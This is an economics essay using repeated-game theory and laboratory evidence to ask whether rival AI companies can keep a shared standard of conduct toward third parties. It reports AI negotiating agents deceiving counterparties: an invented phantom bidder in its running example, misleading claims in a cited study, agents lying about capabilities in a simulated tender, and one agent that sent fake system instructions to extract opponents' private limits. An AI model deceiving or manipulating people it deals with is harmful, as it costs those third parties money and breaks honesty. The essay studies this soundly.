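# Can a few competing firms hold a common standard of conduct? Oligopoly theory applied to AI companies

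## What is a conduct floor, and why would a firm break one?

A conduct floor is a minimum standard that rival firms may all hold to in how their products treat people who never bought them. Each firm may be able to make money by dropping below it. Economists have long studied when a few rival sellers can all keep their prices up without signing an agreement, and the same reasoning applies to conduct floors. AI companies are a natural test because few firms build the strongest systems, and those systems increasingly deal with strangers on a customer's behalf.

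Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. A landlord asks Alder's agent to let a flat. An applicant offers 1,200 a month, and the agent falsely replies that somebody else has already offered 1,300. The applicant pays 1,300, and the pleased landlord tells other landlords. Birch's agent also bargains hard, but Birch has set it up not to invent rival bidders, and its landlords settle for 1,200. After a few months, some of them move to Alder.

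Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's model Claude bargained over the real belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals. Anthropic concluded that the policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". By October, the company was asking law firms how a good lawyer presses a client's case while still respecting a reasonable outcome, according to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a policy at Anthropic would become a conduct floor only if competitors kept to something similar.

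Agents also mislead the other side in tests. *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had pairs of agents haggle over household goods. Each agent had a private limit, which was the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In some rounds one agent knew both limits, and a separate AI model scored how truthfully that agent talked about its own, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful). A score of 2 meant that the agent kept quiet without misleading anyone. The five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, mostly because they made misleading claims rather than telling outright lies. The paper notes that "lying" is a metaphor when the speaker is a program. *Chinese AI agents also able to lie and scheme* (China Economic Review, 2026), summarising a Reuters report, describes agents on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot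 that lied about their capabilities to win a simulated tender, and kept lying when told to try again.

### The terms

A conduct floor is a minimum standard of behaviour that several competing firms all keep. The flat-hunter in the example is a third party, meaning someone affected by a product who is neither its maker nor its buyer. She may well have bought an agent from Birch, but she is still a third party to Alder. Alder is undercutting, meaning it has dropped below the standard its rival keeps. Economists normally use "undercutting" for price, but here it also covers conduct.

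A firm can break a conduct floor without deciding to. A company may have committed itself to fair dealing, but whether its agent deals fairly depends on how the agent interprets that commitment in the middle of a negotiation, a weak point that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the "specification-execution gap." Perhaps nobody at Alder approved the phantom bidder, and the company trained its agent to get good rents without looking closely at how it got them. Either way, the applicant loses money and Birch loses the same landlords.

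Alder and Birch form an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each must take into account how the others will respond. Birch has to consider what Alder does, whereas a wheat farmer can ignore what a neighbor charges.

In late 2026 the strongest AI models on general sale come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are also large suppliers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists all six as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The main Chinese suppliers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba and other makers of models that anyone can download and alter form a fringe that may remain outside any common standard.

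### What can hold a floor up

Sometimes the law sets the floor. Felstead's example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report on them. A firm that falls short is accountable to a regulator, whatever its rivals do.

Companies can also write a floor into an agreement. Felstead considers several things AI developers might agree on, including joint safety tests, sharing incident reports, common technical standards, and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. If a firm breaks such an agreement, the other signatories can use whatever remedies the text gives them. The firm may also have to answer to competition authorities for having signed the agreement, which is Felstead's main worry.

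A standard may also be unwritten. Each firm keeps it because the others do, and because it expects them to drop it if it does. Economists call this kind of restraint, kept up without any agreement, tacit collusion. The usual example is two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. Each owner can see the other's prices, so they never need to speak. Neither cuts its price, because the other would match the cut by the afternoon and both would then sell about as much petrol as before for less money. The word "collusion" suggests wrongdoing, but the same logic applies when two companies both decline to deceive flat-hunters.

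An agreement that sets no penalty and that no court is likely to enforce works much like an unwritten floor, because both depend on how the other firms will respond if one breaks it. So the hard question for voluntary standards, written or not, is whether the firms' own incentives are enough to sustain them.

### The payoffs

Some invented numbers make those incentives easier to follow. Each is a firm's profit in one period, say a year, in arbitrary units. If Alder and Birch both keep the floor, each earns 10. If only one keeps it, that firm earns 5 and the other earns 13, because customers move to the firm that undercuts. If neither keeps it, their profits depend on who bears the cost, and there are three cases.

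| | Case A: the public or the state turns on the whole industry | Case B: most of the harm stays with outsiders | Case C: restraint costs the industry money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the floor | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| One undercuts | 13 for it, 5 for the other | 13 for it, 5 for the other | 13 for it, 5 for the other |
| Neither keeps the floor | 6 each | 9 each | 11 each |
| Gain from undercutting if the rival keeps the floor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
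| Gain from undercutting if the rival undercuts | 1 | 4 | 6 |

In case A, people hear enough stories about phantom bidders that they refuse to deal with any company's agent, or a legislature passes rules that hurt everyone. In case B, the flat-hunters lose money, but they are scattered and few of them ever find out, so the industry loses only a little goodwill. In case C, the floor is expensive to maintain. Honest agents earn less for their customers, checking the agents' behaviour takes staff, and every company would be slightly richer if they all dropped the floor.

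Suppose the firms meet only once and choose at the same moment, so Birch does not know what Alder will do. If Alder keeps the floor, Birch earns 10 by keeping it too and 13 by undercutting. If Alder undercuts, Birch earns 5 by keeping the floor and 6, 9 or 11 by undercutting too. In all three cases, Birch earns more by undercutting whatever Alder does, so game theorists call undercutting its dominant choice. Alder faces the same numbers, so both firms undercut.

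In cases A and B this leaves the two firms worse off than if they had both held back, at 6 or 9 each instead of 10. That is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually mean by a "race to the bottom". Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who in 2019 described the race to the bottom on AI safety as a collective action problem, in which all parties would gain from cooperating but each believes it should defect. Case C is not a collective action problem for Alder and Birch, because they end up at 11 each, better off than under the floor, and only third parties lose.

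The gap between 13 and 10 is the temptation, the amount a firm gains in one period by undercutting while its rivals keep the standard. Real firms compete repeatedly, so a firm that expects its rivals to respond must weigh this one-time gain against lower profits later. Repetition can sustain the floor in cases A and B if firms care enough about the future. In case C, the threat to abandon the floor does not deter firms from undercutting.

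Companies also care about things other than profit. Founders and staff may want their product to be honest, and a company that values this at more than 3 units a period would keep the floor as long as its rival did. To keep the floor alone, it would have to value honesty at more than 5 units. Felstead reviews the public pledges of several AI developers and is not persuaded by them, because these are private companies with reasons to beat each other. That may be a little harsh on the people involved, but a floor that needs every firm to be high-minded is weak, so it makes sense to start with profit.

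### Does lying actually pay?

The table takes it for granted that the undercutter earns more. The experiments on negotiating agents support that less firmly than one might expect.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. One entry was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, and because so many talks failed, it struggled to gain much for itself. Warm agents did better on the whole, but they were not always honest. One strong performer posed as a therapist while under orders to extract as much value as possible, and another sent fake system instructions that tricked its opponents into revealing their private limits.

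In Anthropic's trials, aggressive bargaining gained little. Employees in *Project Deal* who told their agents to bargain hard did not sell more or pay less, once the company allowed for their higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) had staff trade books through agents. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and half to see that others also got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from the company's cheapest model to a stronger one raised the score about six times as much, by Colliander's account. If that held generally, a company could win more customers by improving its model than by loosening its rules. But these were colleagues swapping possessions, all represented by one company's models, and a ruthless agent does not necessarily lie.

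Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that misleading the other side earned ordinary, untrained models nothing. Even when the seller knew both limits and the buyer did not, the seller got less than half of the surplus, the gap between the two limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers kept 29 per cent of it. All five models showed this pattern, which is the reverse of what standard bargaining theory predicts. The less honest models also earned no more on average than the others, but we can learn very little from this, because each model was bargaining against itself and its average share was bound to be near one half.

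The results changed when the researchers trained a small downloadable model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with its share of the surplus as the only reward. A trained buyer moved the price in its own favour by about 45 per cent of the surplus. A trained seller moved it by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method, and with the more effective method the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. Honesty scores also fell, by up to 0.72 points for sellers, although the training did not reward deception as such. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from deception, because the messages stayed bland and the offers did most of the damage. Still, this is the closest thing in the evidence to a 13 and a 5.

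The same experiment gives a hint about the bottom row. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, fewer deals closed, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the surplus. An industry full of such agents would be selling a worse service, which points to case A or B over case C, at least where the other side can refuse to deal, which flat-hunters in a tight market often can't.

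### Who gains from a price agreement, and who from a floor

Case A has the same payoff structure as an ordinary price war. The two petrol stations earn 10 each if both keep the price high and 6 each if both cut it. If only one cuts, it earns 13 and the other earns 5. If both show restraint, the owners earn 20 between them instead of 12, and motorists pay the extra 8.

The main benefit of a conduct floor goes to the flat-hunter, who pays neither Alder nor Birch. Any benefit to the firms is indirect, for example through public trust or because legislators see no need for a new law. Compared with having no floor, each firm gains 4 units a period in case A, gains 1 in case B and loses 1 in case C. Price agreements have no equivalent of case C, because owners who earned less at the high price than in open competition would lower it. A conduct floor does not adjust in this way, because decent treatment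 of a flat-hunter depends on her interests, not Alder's.

Motorists reward the station that cuts its price, and landlords likewise reward the company whose agent invents a bidder. But the motorist's saving comes from the station owners' margins, so competition authorities welcome it, whereas the landlord's extra 100 a month comes from the applicant. She has no subscription to cancel, so she can only walk away from the deal, and to do that she would have to suspect that the other bidder does not exist.

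## When does it pay a firm to keep a standard that its rivals keep?

Whether Alder's extra 3 units are worth taking depends on what Birch does in the years that follow.

Suppose each firm plans to keep the floor until either one breaks it, and then to abandon it for good. Real companies are probably more forgiving, but this rule simplifies the arithmetic.

### The arithmetic

Let T be what a lone undercutter earns in a year (13), R what each firm earns when both are restrained (10), and P what each earns when neither is (6, 9 or 11, depending on the case). The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value to the firm today of a unit of profit next year. A unit the year after is worth δ². A firm that can borrow and lend at 10 per cent has a δ of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, because 0.91 in the bank today grows to 1 in a year.

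If Alder keeps the floor for good, its profits are worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If it undercuts now, it earns T once and P in every later year:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Alder faces the same choice every year until somebody breaks the floor, so if undercutting doesn't pay now it won't pay later either. Keeping the floor pays when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Moving the δ terms to one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and since T is larger than P, we can divide:

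δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which restraint pays. The numerator is the temptation, which is 3 in all three cases. The denominator is how far the undercutter's profit falls once its rival responds.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit each when neither keeps the floor (P) | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Critical discount factor | 3/7, about 0.43 | 3/4, or 0.75 | 3/2, which no firm can reach |
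| Value of keeping the floor if δ = 0.6 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Value of undercutting if δ = 0.6 | 22 | 26.5 | 29.5 |

A firm with a δ of 0.6 would keep the floor in case A and break it in case B. For comparison, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, works out the textbook price agreement. Two sellers of the same good split the profit, an undercutter takes all of it for one period, and the price war that follows leaves both with nothing. The critical discount factor for that agreement is 0.5, so a conduct floor is a little easier to hold than a price agreement in case A and a good deal harder in case B.

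Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that this kind of threat can sustain restraint. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state his result in general form. Firms that are patient enough can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to the one-shot result, if a breach sends them back to the one-shot result for good. The threat is believable because once Birch has dropped the floor, Alder earns more by dropping it too.

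### When both firms would rather be lax

In case C, each firm would most like to undercut alone (13), followed by both being lax (11), both being restrained (10), and being restrained alone (5). Game theorists call this order of payoffs Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses the same order for players' payoffs in each round of a simulated AI race.

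Friedman's result doesn't apply here, because the firms prefer the one-shot outcome to the floor. If Alder breaks the floor and Birch retaliates by becoming lax, Alder earns 13 in the first year and 11 a year after that, which beats the 10 a year it would earn by keeping the floor. The more patient Alder is, the more it gains by breaking the floor. At a δ of 0.9, keeping the floor is worth 100 and breaking it is worth 112.

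The floor may still be worth having, because flat-hunters might gain far more from it than the 1 unit a year it costs each company. But flat-hunters aren't players in the game. For the floor to hold, either someone else has to change the payoffs, for instance a court that makes companies pay for their agents' lies, or the companies have to threaten each other with something other than lowering their own standards.

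### Harsher punishments

Going back to ordinary competition is a mild punishment, so economists have looked for stronger ones. Abreu (1986), in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames*, found that when all firms share the punishment equally, the most effective punishment has two phases, which he called the stick and the carrot. The firms first go through a short period that is very bad for all of them, then return to restraint.

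Suppose that after a breach Alder and Birch cut their prices so far that each earns only 2 for a year, and then both go back to the floor and earn 10 again. An undercutter gains 3 this year and loses 8 next year, so the threat deters it if 8δ is at least 3, or δ is at least 0.375.

Birch also has to be willing to fight the price war. Suppose it could earn 5 that year by keeping its own prices up while Alder cuts, which is 3 more than it would earn by fighting. If the price war starts again whenever a firm skips it, Birch would then earn 2 the next year instead of 10. The calculation is the same as before, and the answer is again 0.375. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that firms inflict punishments that hurt themselves because failing to do so would prolong the punishment and delay the reward. Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) generalised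 the idea by treating a strategy as a path that the firms mean to follow, a punishment for leaving it, and a punishment for leaving the punishment.

In case B, the threat of a price war halves the critical discount factor, from 0.75 to 0.375. P no longer enters the calculation, because the firms never settle into being lax together. In theory, the same threat therefore works in case C too.

The threat of a price war can fail because Alder and Birch can talk. After breaching the standard, Alder could apologise and suggest that they skip the price war and start afresh. Birch would earn 10 this year instead of 2, so it would be inclined to agree, and if both firms foresee this, the threat deters neither of them. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that such threats are implausible when punishing one player hurts the others, and found that in many games the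 prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation can last. In case C, the firms would each earn 11 by dropping both the floor and the price-war threat, even before any breach, so I would not expect a floor there to survive unless somebody other than the two firms wants it.

### What can one AI company do to another?

In the basic calculation, a firm threatens to become as lax as its rival, but much of the harm from carrying out that threat falls on people who did nothing wrong. If Birch matches Alder in case B, Alder loses 1 unit a year, and every applicant who deals with a Birch agent can then expect a phantom bidder too.

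If Birch's founders would never let its agent lie, whatever Alder did, Alder can undercut Birch and collect 13 every year without fear of retaliation. A slightly less scrupulous Birch might have kept Alder honest by threatening to drop the standard too. So a company that sincerely holds its standard needs another way to deter undercutting.

Birch could punish Alder by cutting prices. Ivaldi and colleagues mention temporary price wars that push profits below the normal competitive level, and also retaliation aimed at a single firm. In their example, the Compagnie Maritime Belge case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival's vessels. Birch might offer steep discounts to landlords in the cities where Alder does most of its business. This would do applicants no extra harm and would save landlords money. But each discount would cost Birch money,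 so it would again be tempted to call off the punishment, and a rich rival could outlast the discounts. Anthropic had 131 billion dollars on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for a stock-market listing.

Firms that compete in several markets can keep a common standard more easily. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep prices high in one market and 0.67 in another, where they face an extra competitor. If cheating in either market ends restraint in both, 0.6 is enough for both. The large AI developers compete in chat subscriptions, coding tools and business services, so a firm that loses business to a rival's dishonest letting agent could retaliate in a market where the rival has more to lose.

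Public exposure is a cheaper punishment. Birch could publish transcripts in which Alder's agent invents bidders, and since this costs Birch little, it has no strong reason to leave Alder unpunished. The harm to Alder depends on who reads the transcripts. A bank might cancel its contract, but a landlord who learns that Alder's agent gets an extra 100 a month out of applicants may well sign up. If the public concludes that all such agents lie, Birch loses too, because the companies share a reputation.

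Finally, firms can shut an undercutter out of things they do together. Ivaldi and colleagues note that joint ventures and cooperation agreements give firms extra ways to retaliate, such as investing less in the venture. Among AI companies, the obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. With a δ of 0.6, losing a place in such a body would have to cost the undercutter at least 1 unit a year in case B and at least 3 units a year in case C, on top of the return to joint laxity. That yearly loss is as large as the temptation itself, which seems a lot to ask of a forum for exchanging safety information. A body that controlled something its members could not do without, such as a certificate that large customers insist on, might come closer to imposing such a loss.

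### Too many stable outcomes

Strong punishments can sustain a minimum standard, but they can also sustain almost any other conduct. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists passed it around before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version for players who discount the future and make only threats they would carry out.

Under the theorem, two firms that are patient enough can sustain any pair of average profits they can jointly produce, as long as each gets more than the lowest profit its rival can hold it to. In case A, that minimum is 6 for Birch, because Birch can get at least 6 by undercutting, whatever Alder does, and Alder can hold it to 6 by undercutting too. With three or more firms, the theorem needs a further condition, which ensures that firms can reward whoever carries out a punishment.

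The theorem also allows uneven arrangements. In case A, Alder and Birch could both keep the floor two years out of three, and in the third year Alder could lie to flat-hunters while Birch does not. Alder would average 11 a year and Birch about 8.3. Because 8.3 is more than the 6 Birch can guarantee itself, Birch would accept this if it were patient enough and expected to do worse by objecting. The theorem also makes case C clearer. Each firm there can guarantee itself 11 by being lax, so no threat made up only of the two choices in the table can get it to keep the floor and earn 10. If a rival can also start a price war, the guarantee falls to 5 in the example above, and the floor becomes possible again.

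In all three cases, permanent laxity is also stable, since neither firm gains by being restrained alone. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that firms able to sustain a monopoly price may still compete in each period as if it were the last, and that one cannot tell from theory alone which will happen. So a floor that passes the test in the formula will hold only if the firms also find it and each believes that the others have found the same one.

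Reaching a shared understanding of what counts as a breach is harder for conduct than for petrol prices, which are posted on a sign. Even in ordinary markets, Ivaldi and colleagues point out, rivals may be unsure whether restraint rules out only price cuts or also quality improvements and Christmas promotions. "Never invent another bidder" is clear enough for two companies to arrive at separately. But "Deal fairly with applicants" doesn't settle whether an agent may dodge the question when an applicant asks if anyone else is interested, so Birch could read Alder's honest interpretation as a breach.

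Public statements can help firms settle on one outcome. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, called for tools to slow AI development deliberately across the industry. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

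Firms can converge more easily on a precise rule than on a shared sentiment. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports, he wants a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day hold. OpenAI answered within hours with two principles for the industry. A rival can copy a 14-day hold exactly and can tell whether it has done so. These proposals concern the speed of research, though, not how agents treat strangers. Announcing a rule also doesn't change what each firm earns by breaking it. Announcements therefore help in cases A and B, where a lasting floor exists and the firms might otherwise miss it, but do little in case C.

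### How far ahead do AI companies look?

At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a firm's discount factor is 0.91, above the 0.75 that case B requires. On that basis, two patient companies should be able to maintain a floor in either of the first two cases, but firms also have other reasons to care less about next year's profits.

Another is that the same firms may not be competing on similar terms next year. Ivaldi and colleagues model a market in which, with some probability ρ each year, one firm makes a breakthrough that drives the others out. This lowers the effective discount factor from δ to (1 − ρ)δ, because rivals can no longer punish a firm that has won or gone under. The prospect of winning doesn't affect the choice to undercut, because in their model an undercutter is as likely to make the breakthrough as a restrained firm. With a δ of 0.91, the floor fails once the yearly chance of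 such a breakthrough passes about 17 per cent in case B and about 53 per cent in case A.

Some AI companies describe their situation in roughly these terms. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It is hard to put a yearly probability on that, but 17 per cent doesn't seem too high for a company that believes it. The model may even understate the temptation to undercut. If the income from undercutting also helps a firm to win the race, the temptation is larger than 3. Similarly, Ivaldi and colleagues argue that where customers gain from using what others use, one round of undercutting can tip the market permanently and leave rivals with little means of retaliating.

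A known end date would be worse still. If Alder and Birch both knew that competition would end in 2030, neither would have any reason for restraint in the last year, so neither could make a credible threat in the year before, and so on back to the present. Fudenberg and Maskin describe this as the classic result for a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. They also show that if each firm thinks there is even a small chance that the other would retaliate even at a loss to itself, restraint can last for most of a long but finite game. Nobody knows when a decisive breakthrough in AI will come, if one does, so the (1 − ρ) version is probably the better description.

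Financial trouble also makes a firm give less weight to future profits, and the evidence for this comes mostly from airlines. Busse (2002), in *Firm Financial Condition and Airline Price Wars*, studied 14 major carriers between 1985 and 1992 and found that those in worse financial condition, particularly those deep in debt, were more likely to start price wars. Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback and Contagion through Distressed Competition*, describe how firms in distress compete harder, which cuts profit margins and deepens the distress. The damage also spreads to healthy firms. Dou, Johnson and Wu, in *Market Competition and Shock Propagation*, studied local natural disasters and found that both the firms that were hit and their unaffected competitors cut margins by about 0.8 percentage points, partly because tacit collusion weakened.

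Those studies are about prices, but *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* also covers lost baggage and late flights, which are closer to conduct. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress, even though passengers notice a lost suitcase and can choose another airline. It was better in bankruptcy than in distress. A struggling company would presumably find it even easier to cut spending that benefits people who are not its customers.

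Mowshowitz counts Anthropic as profitable, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, but he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars. A firm with commitments that large has to keep its revenue growing, much as an indebted airline has to fill its seats.

Fast growth makes restraint easier, because the gain from breaking the standard today is small relative to future profits. In the model of Ivaldi and colleagues, growth at a rate g raises the effective discount factor from δ to (1 + g)δ. If the yearly chance of a knockout breakthrough is 20 per cent, a firm with a δ of 0.91 has an effective factor of 0.73, too low for case B. Growth of 15 per cent a year raises it to 0.84, which is enough. Ivaldi and colleagues add that growing markets also tend to attract entrants, who make restraint harder, so growth helps reliably only where entry is difficult.

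Ownership can also lengthen a firm's horizon. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose a majority of its directors, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore have trouble forcing the company to improve a quarter's results at the expense of flat-hunters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct", which roughly means third parties. The law leaves that balance to the directors, however, and in Mowshowitz's reading the company will not slow its research alone. Founders with secure votes can wait for next year's profits, but they are still exposed to a rival's breakthrough.

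## How many firms are few enough?

Alder has had only one rival so far. When another company joins the market, a firm that undercuts the others has more customers to win, and every firm usually has less to lose if restraint collapses.

### The textbook result

The textbook price agreement between two identical sellers extends easily to n of them. If they split a yearly profit of 100, each earns 100/n. An undercutter earns the whole 100 for one year and nothing after that, so in the earlier formula T is 100, R is 100/n and P is 0, and the critical discount factor is

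(100 − 100/n)/100 = 1 − 1/n.

To hold the monopoly price, firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 if there are two of them, 0.75 if there are four and 0.9 if there are ten. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that an extra firm makes this harder in two ways. A firm with a smaller share has more to gain by taking the whole market, and it has less to lose afterwards. If firms' discount factor is about 0.6, two of them can hold the monopoly price, but three will sell at cost.

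Restraint is profitable for n firms as long as the interest rate is no higher than 1/(n − 1), which is 100 per cent for two firms and 50 per cent for three. Taken literally, the formula implies that eleven firms facing a rate of 10 per cent could keep up a monopoly price, which is far more firms than any experiment would suggest. It leaves out the difficulty of getting eleven firms to settle on the same price without talking. Ivaldi and colleagues think this gets harder in larger groups, but they found little formal work on it.

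### The same sum for a conduct floor

In case B, most of the harm stays with outsiders, and each firm earns 10 if all keep the floor and 9 if all drop it. Suppose a lone undercutter gains 3 units from each rival whose customers it can poach. With n firms it earns 10 + 3(n − 1) in the year it undercuts, and the critical discount factor is

3(n − 1)/(3(n − 1) + 1).

In case A, where the public or the state turns on the whole industry, the 1 in the denominator becomes a 4.

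| Firms | Price agreement | Floor, case A | Floor, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

A firm with a discount factor of 0.91 would keep a case B floor with at most three rivals. So the three companies with the strongest models on general sale could just about keep one. If the floor had to cover all six large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, each would need to discount the future at less than 7 per cent a year, which seems implausible for companies in a race.

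The weak assumption in this calculation is that Alder gains 3 units from each rival. Perhaps only a fixed group of landlords cares enough about an extra 100 a month to switch, or perhaps Alder has too little computing power to serve more of them. In either case, its gain stays at 3 however many rivals it has, and the critical discount factor stays at 0.75.

A large group would have a different problem in that case. Birch lost 5 units when it was Alder's only rival. If ten firms share the market and Alder's nine rivals split that loss, each loses about 0.6 a year by tolerating Alder, but 1 a year if they all punish it by dropping the floor. They would rather tolerate Alder, at least until a second firm tries the same thing, and Alder can work this out. With these numbers, if there are seven or more firms, each rival loses less by tolerating one cheat than by punishing it.

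### What people do in the laboratory

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, put 168 students into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers. The computer played 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100 for one unit, and production cost nothing. In every round the seller with the lowest price served all the buyers, and sellers who tied for the lowest price split the buyers between them. The same students faced each other for at least 20 rounds, and after each round from then on there was a five-in-six chance of another round.

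In the first half of the experiment the students could not communicate. In the second half they had a minute of typed chat before each round. They could make any promises they liked, but the promises were not binding.

| Sellers | Critical discount factor | Average selling price, no chat | Average selling price, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
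| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

If we treat the five-in-six chance of another round as a discount factor of 0.83, four sellers should have been able to keep the price at 100 without communicating, but their price was 6. Eight sellers should have failed with or without chat, but with it they did slightly better than two sellers without it. The formula doesn't include chat because chat doesn't change what a seller earns by cheating. Chat apparently lets people agree on a price and reassure each other that they will keep to it.

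An agreement on a price of 100 lasted 16 rounds on average among four sellers but fewer than four among eight, and once the price had slipped, sellers seldom got it back up. The effect of talking could continue after the chat ended, however. In six other markets of four sellers, which had the chat only in the first half, the price still averaged 67 in the second half, although it drifted down. So a few rounds of open discussion may do more for a common standard than having two fewer competitors.

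That experiment did not include markets with three sellers, the number that matters most for the strongest AI models. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) tested markets with two to five sellers, who chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, over 25 rounds. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (Horstmann, 2016) rescored the results on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is the price a monopolist would set. Markets with two sellers scored 0.40, those with three 0.03, those with four 0.07 and those with five −0.11, which is a little more competitive than theory predicts.

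Horstmann also compared ten such studies, ran new experiments, and concluded that three sellers compete as hard as four. But a later journal article, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr's *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (2018), found that collusion falls both from two sellers to three and from three to four. It too pooled earlier studies, and it reported two experiments with 368 participants. The drop from two sellers to three is therefore well established, and the drop from three to four is probably real but small enough for a study to miss.

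Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave sellers longer to practice by running markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly learned to hold back from competing, but none of the four-seller markets did so permanently.

In 1968, Dolbear and colleagues tested whether larger groups fail to collude only because cheating is more profitable in them. They set the payoffs so that the incentive to collude was the same for groups of different sizes. By Horstmann's scoring, pairs got 0.30 of the way to the monopoly price, while groups of four made no progress toward it (−0.04). If Dolbear and colleagues are right, a floor is harder to hold in a bigger group even when an undercutter's gain stays fixed at 3.

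Companies should find it easier to coordinate than students who meet as strangers at computer terminals for an hour and earn about 14 pounds. Companies have lawyers, public statements and years to learn each other's habits.

### Cartels outside the laboratory

Actual price-fixing cases seem to contradict the laboratory experiments. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that the European Commission, when judging whether a merger would make silent coordination likely, worried only about two firms of fairly equal size, much as the experiments would suggest. Yet they found that the cartels authorities had prosecuted were starkly different. Hay and Kelly, quoted by Fonseca and Normann, observed in 1974 that larger groups conspire in many cases. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many studies of cartels and found no simple link between an industry's concentration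 and the likelihood of collusion.

Fonseca and Normann have a good explanation for why known cartels would tend to be of middling size. Two firms that can keep prices up without talking have little reason to risk a fine by meeting, and ten firms may gain too little from meeting. In their experiment, chat raised the price by 43 with two sellers, 75 with four and 54 with eight. Authorities see only the cartels that firms chose to form and investigators caught. So the cases show that larger groups can agree on a price when they talk, but they are weak evidence on whether such groups could hold one without talking.

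Levenstein and Suslow also found that cheating breaks up cartels only occasionally. New entrants and changing conditions break them up more often, because members have to renegotiate and often disagree about the terms. Cartels whose organisation lets them adjust are more likely to survive. A conduct floor for AI agents would need constant adjustment, since a rule against inventing bidders may not cover new tactics used by the next model.

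### When a third rating agency arrived

Most of the evidence concerns price, because price is easy to measure. The closest evidence here on a standard that protects people other than the paying customer comes from credit ratings. A rating agency grades how likely a company is to repay its bonds. The company pays for the grade and would like a flattering one, while the investors who rely on it pay nothing. The investors are in roughly the same position as the flat-hunter.

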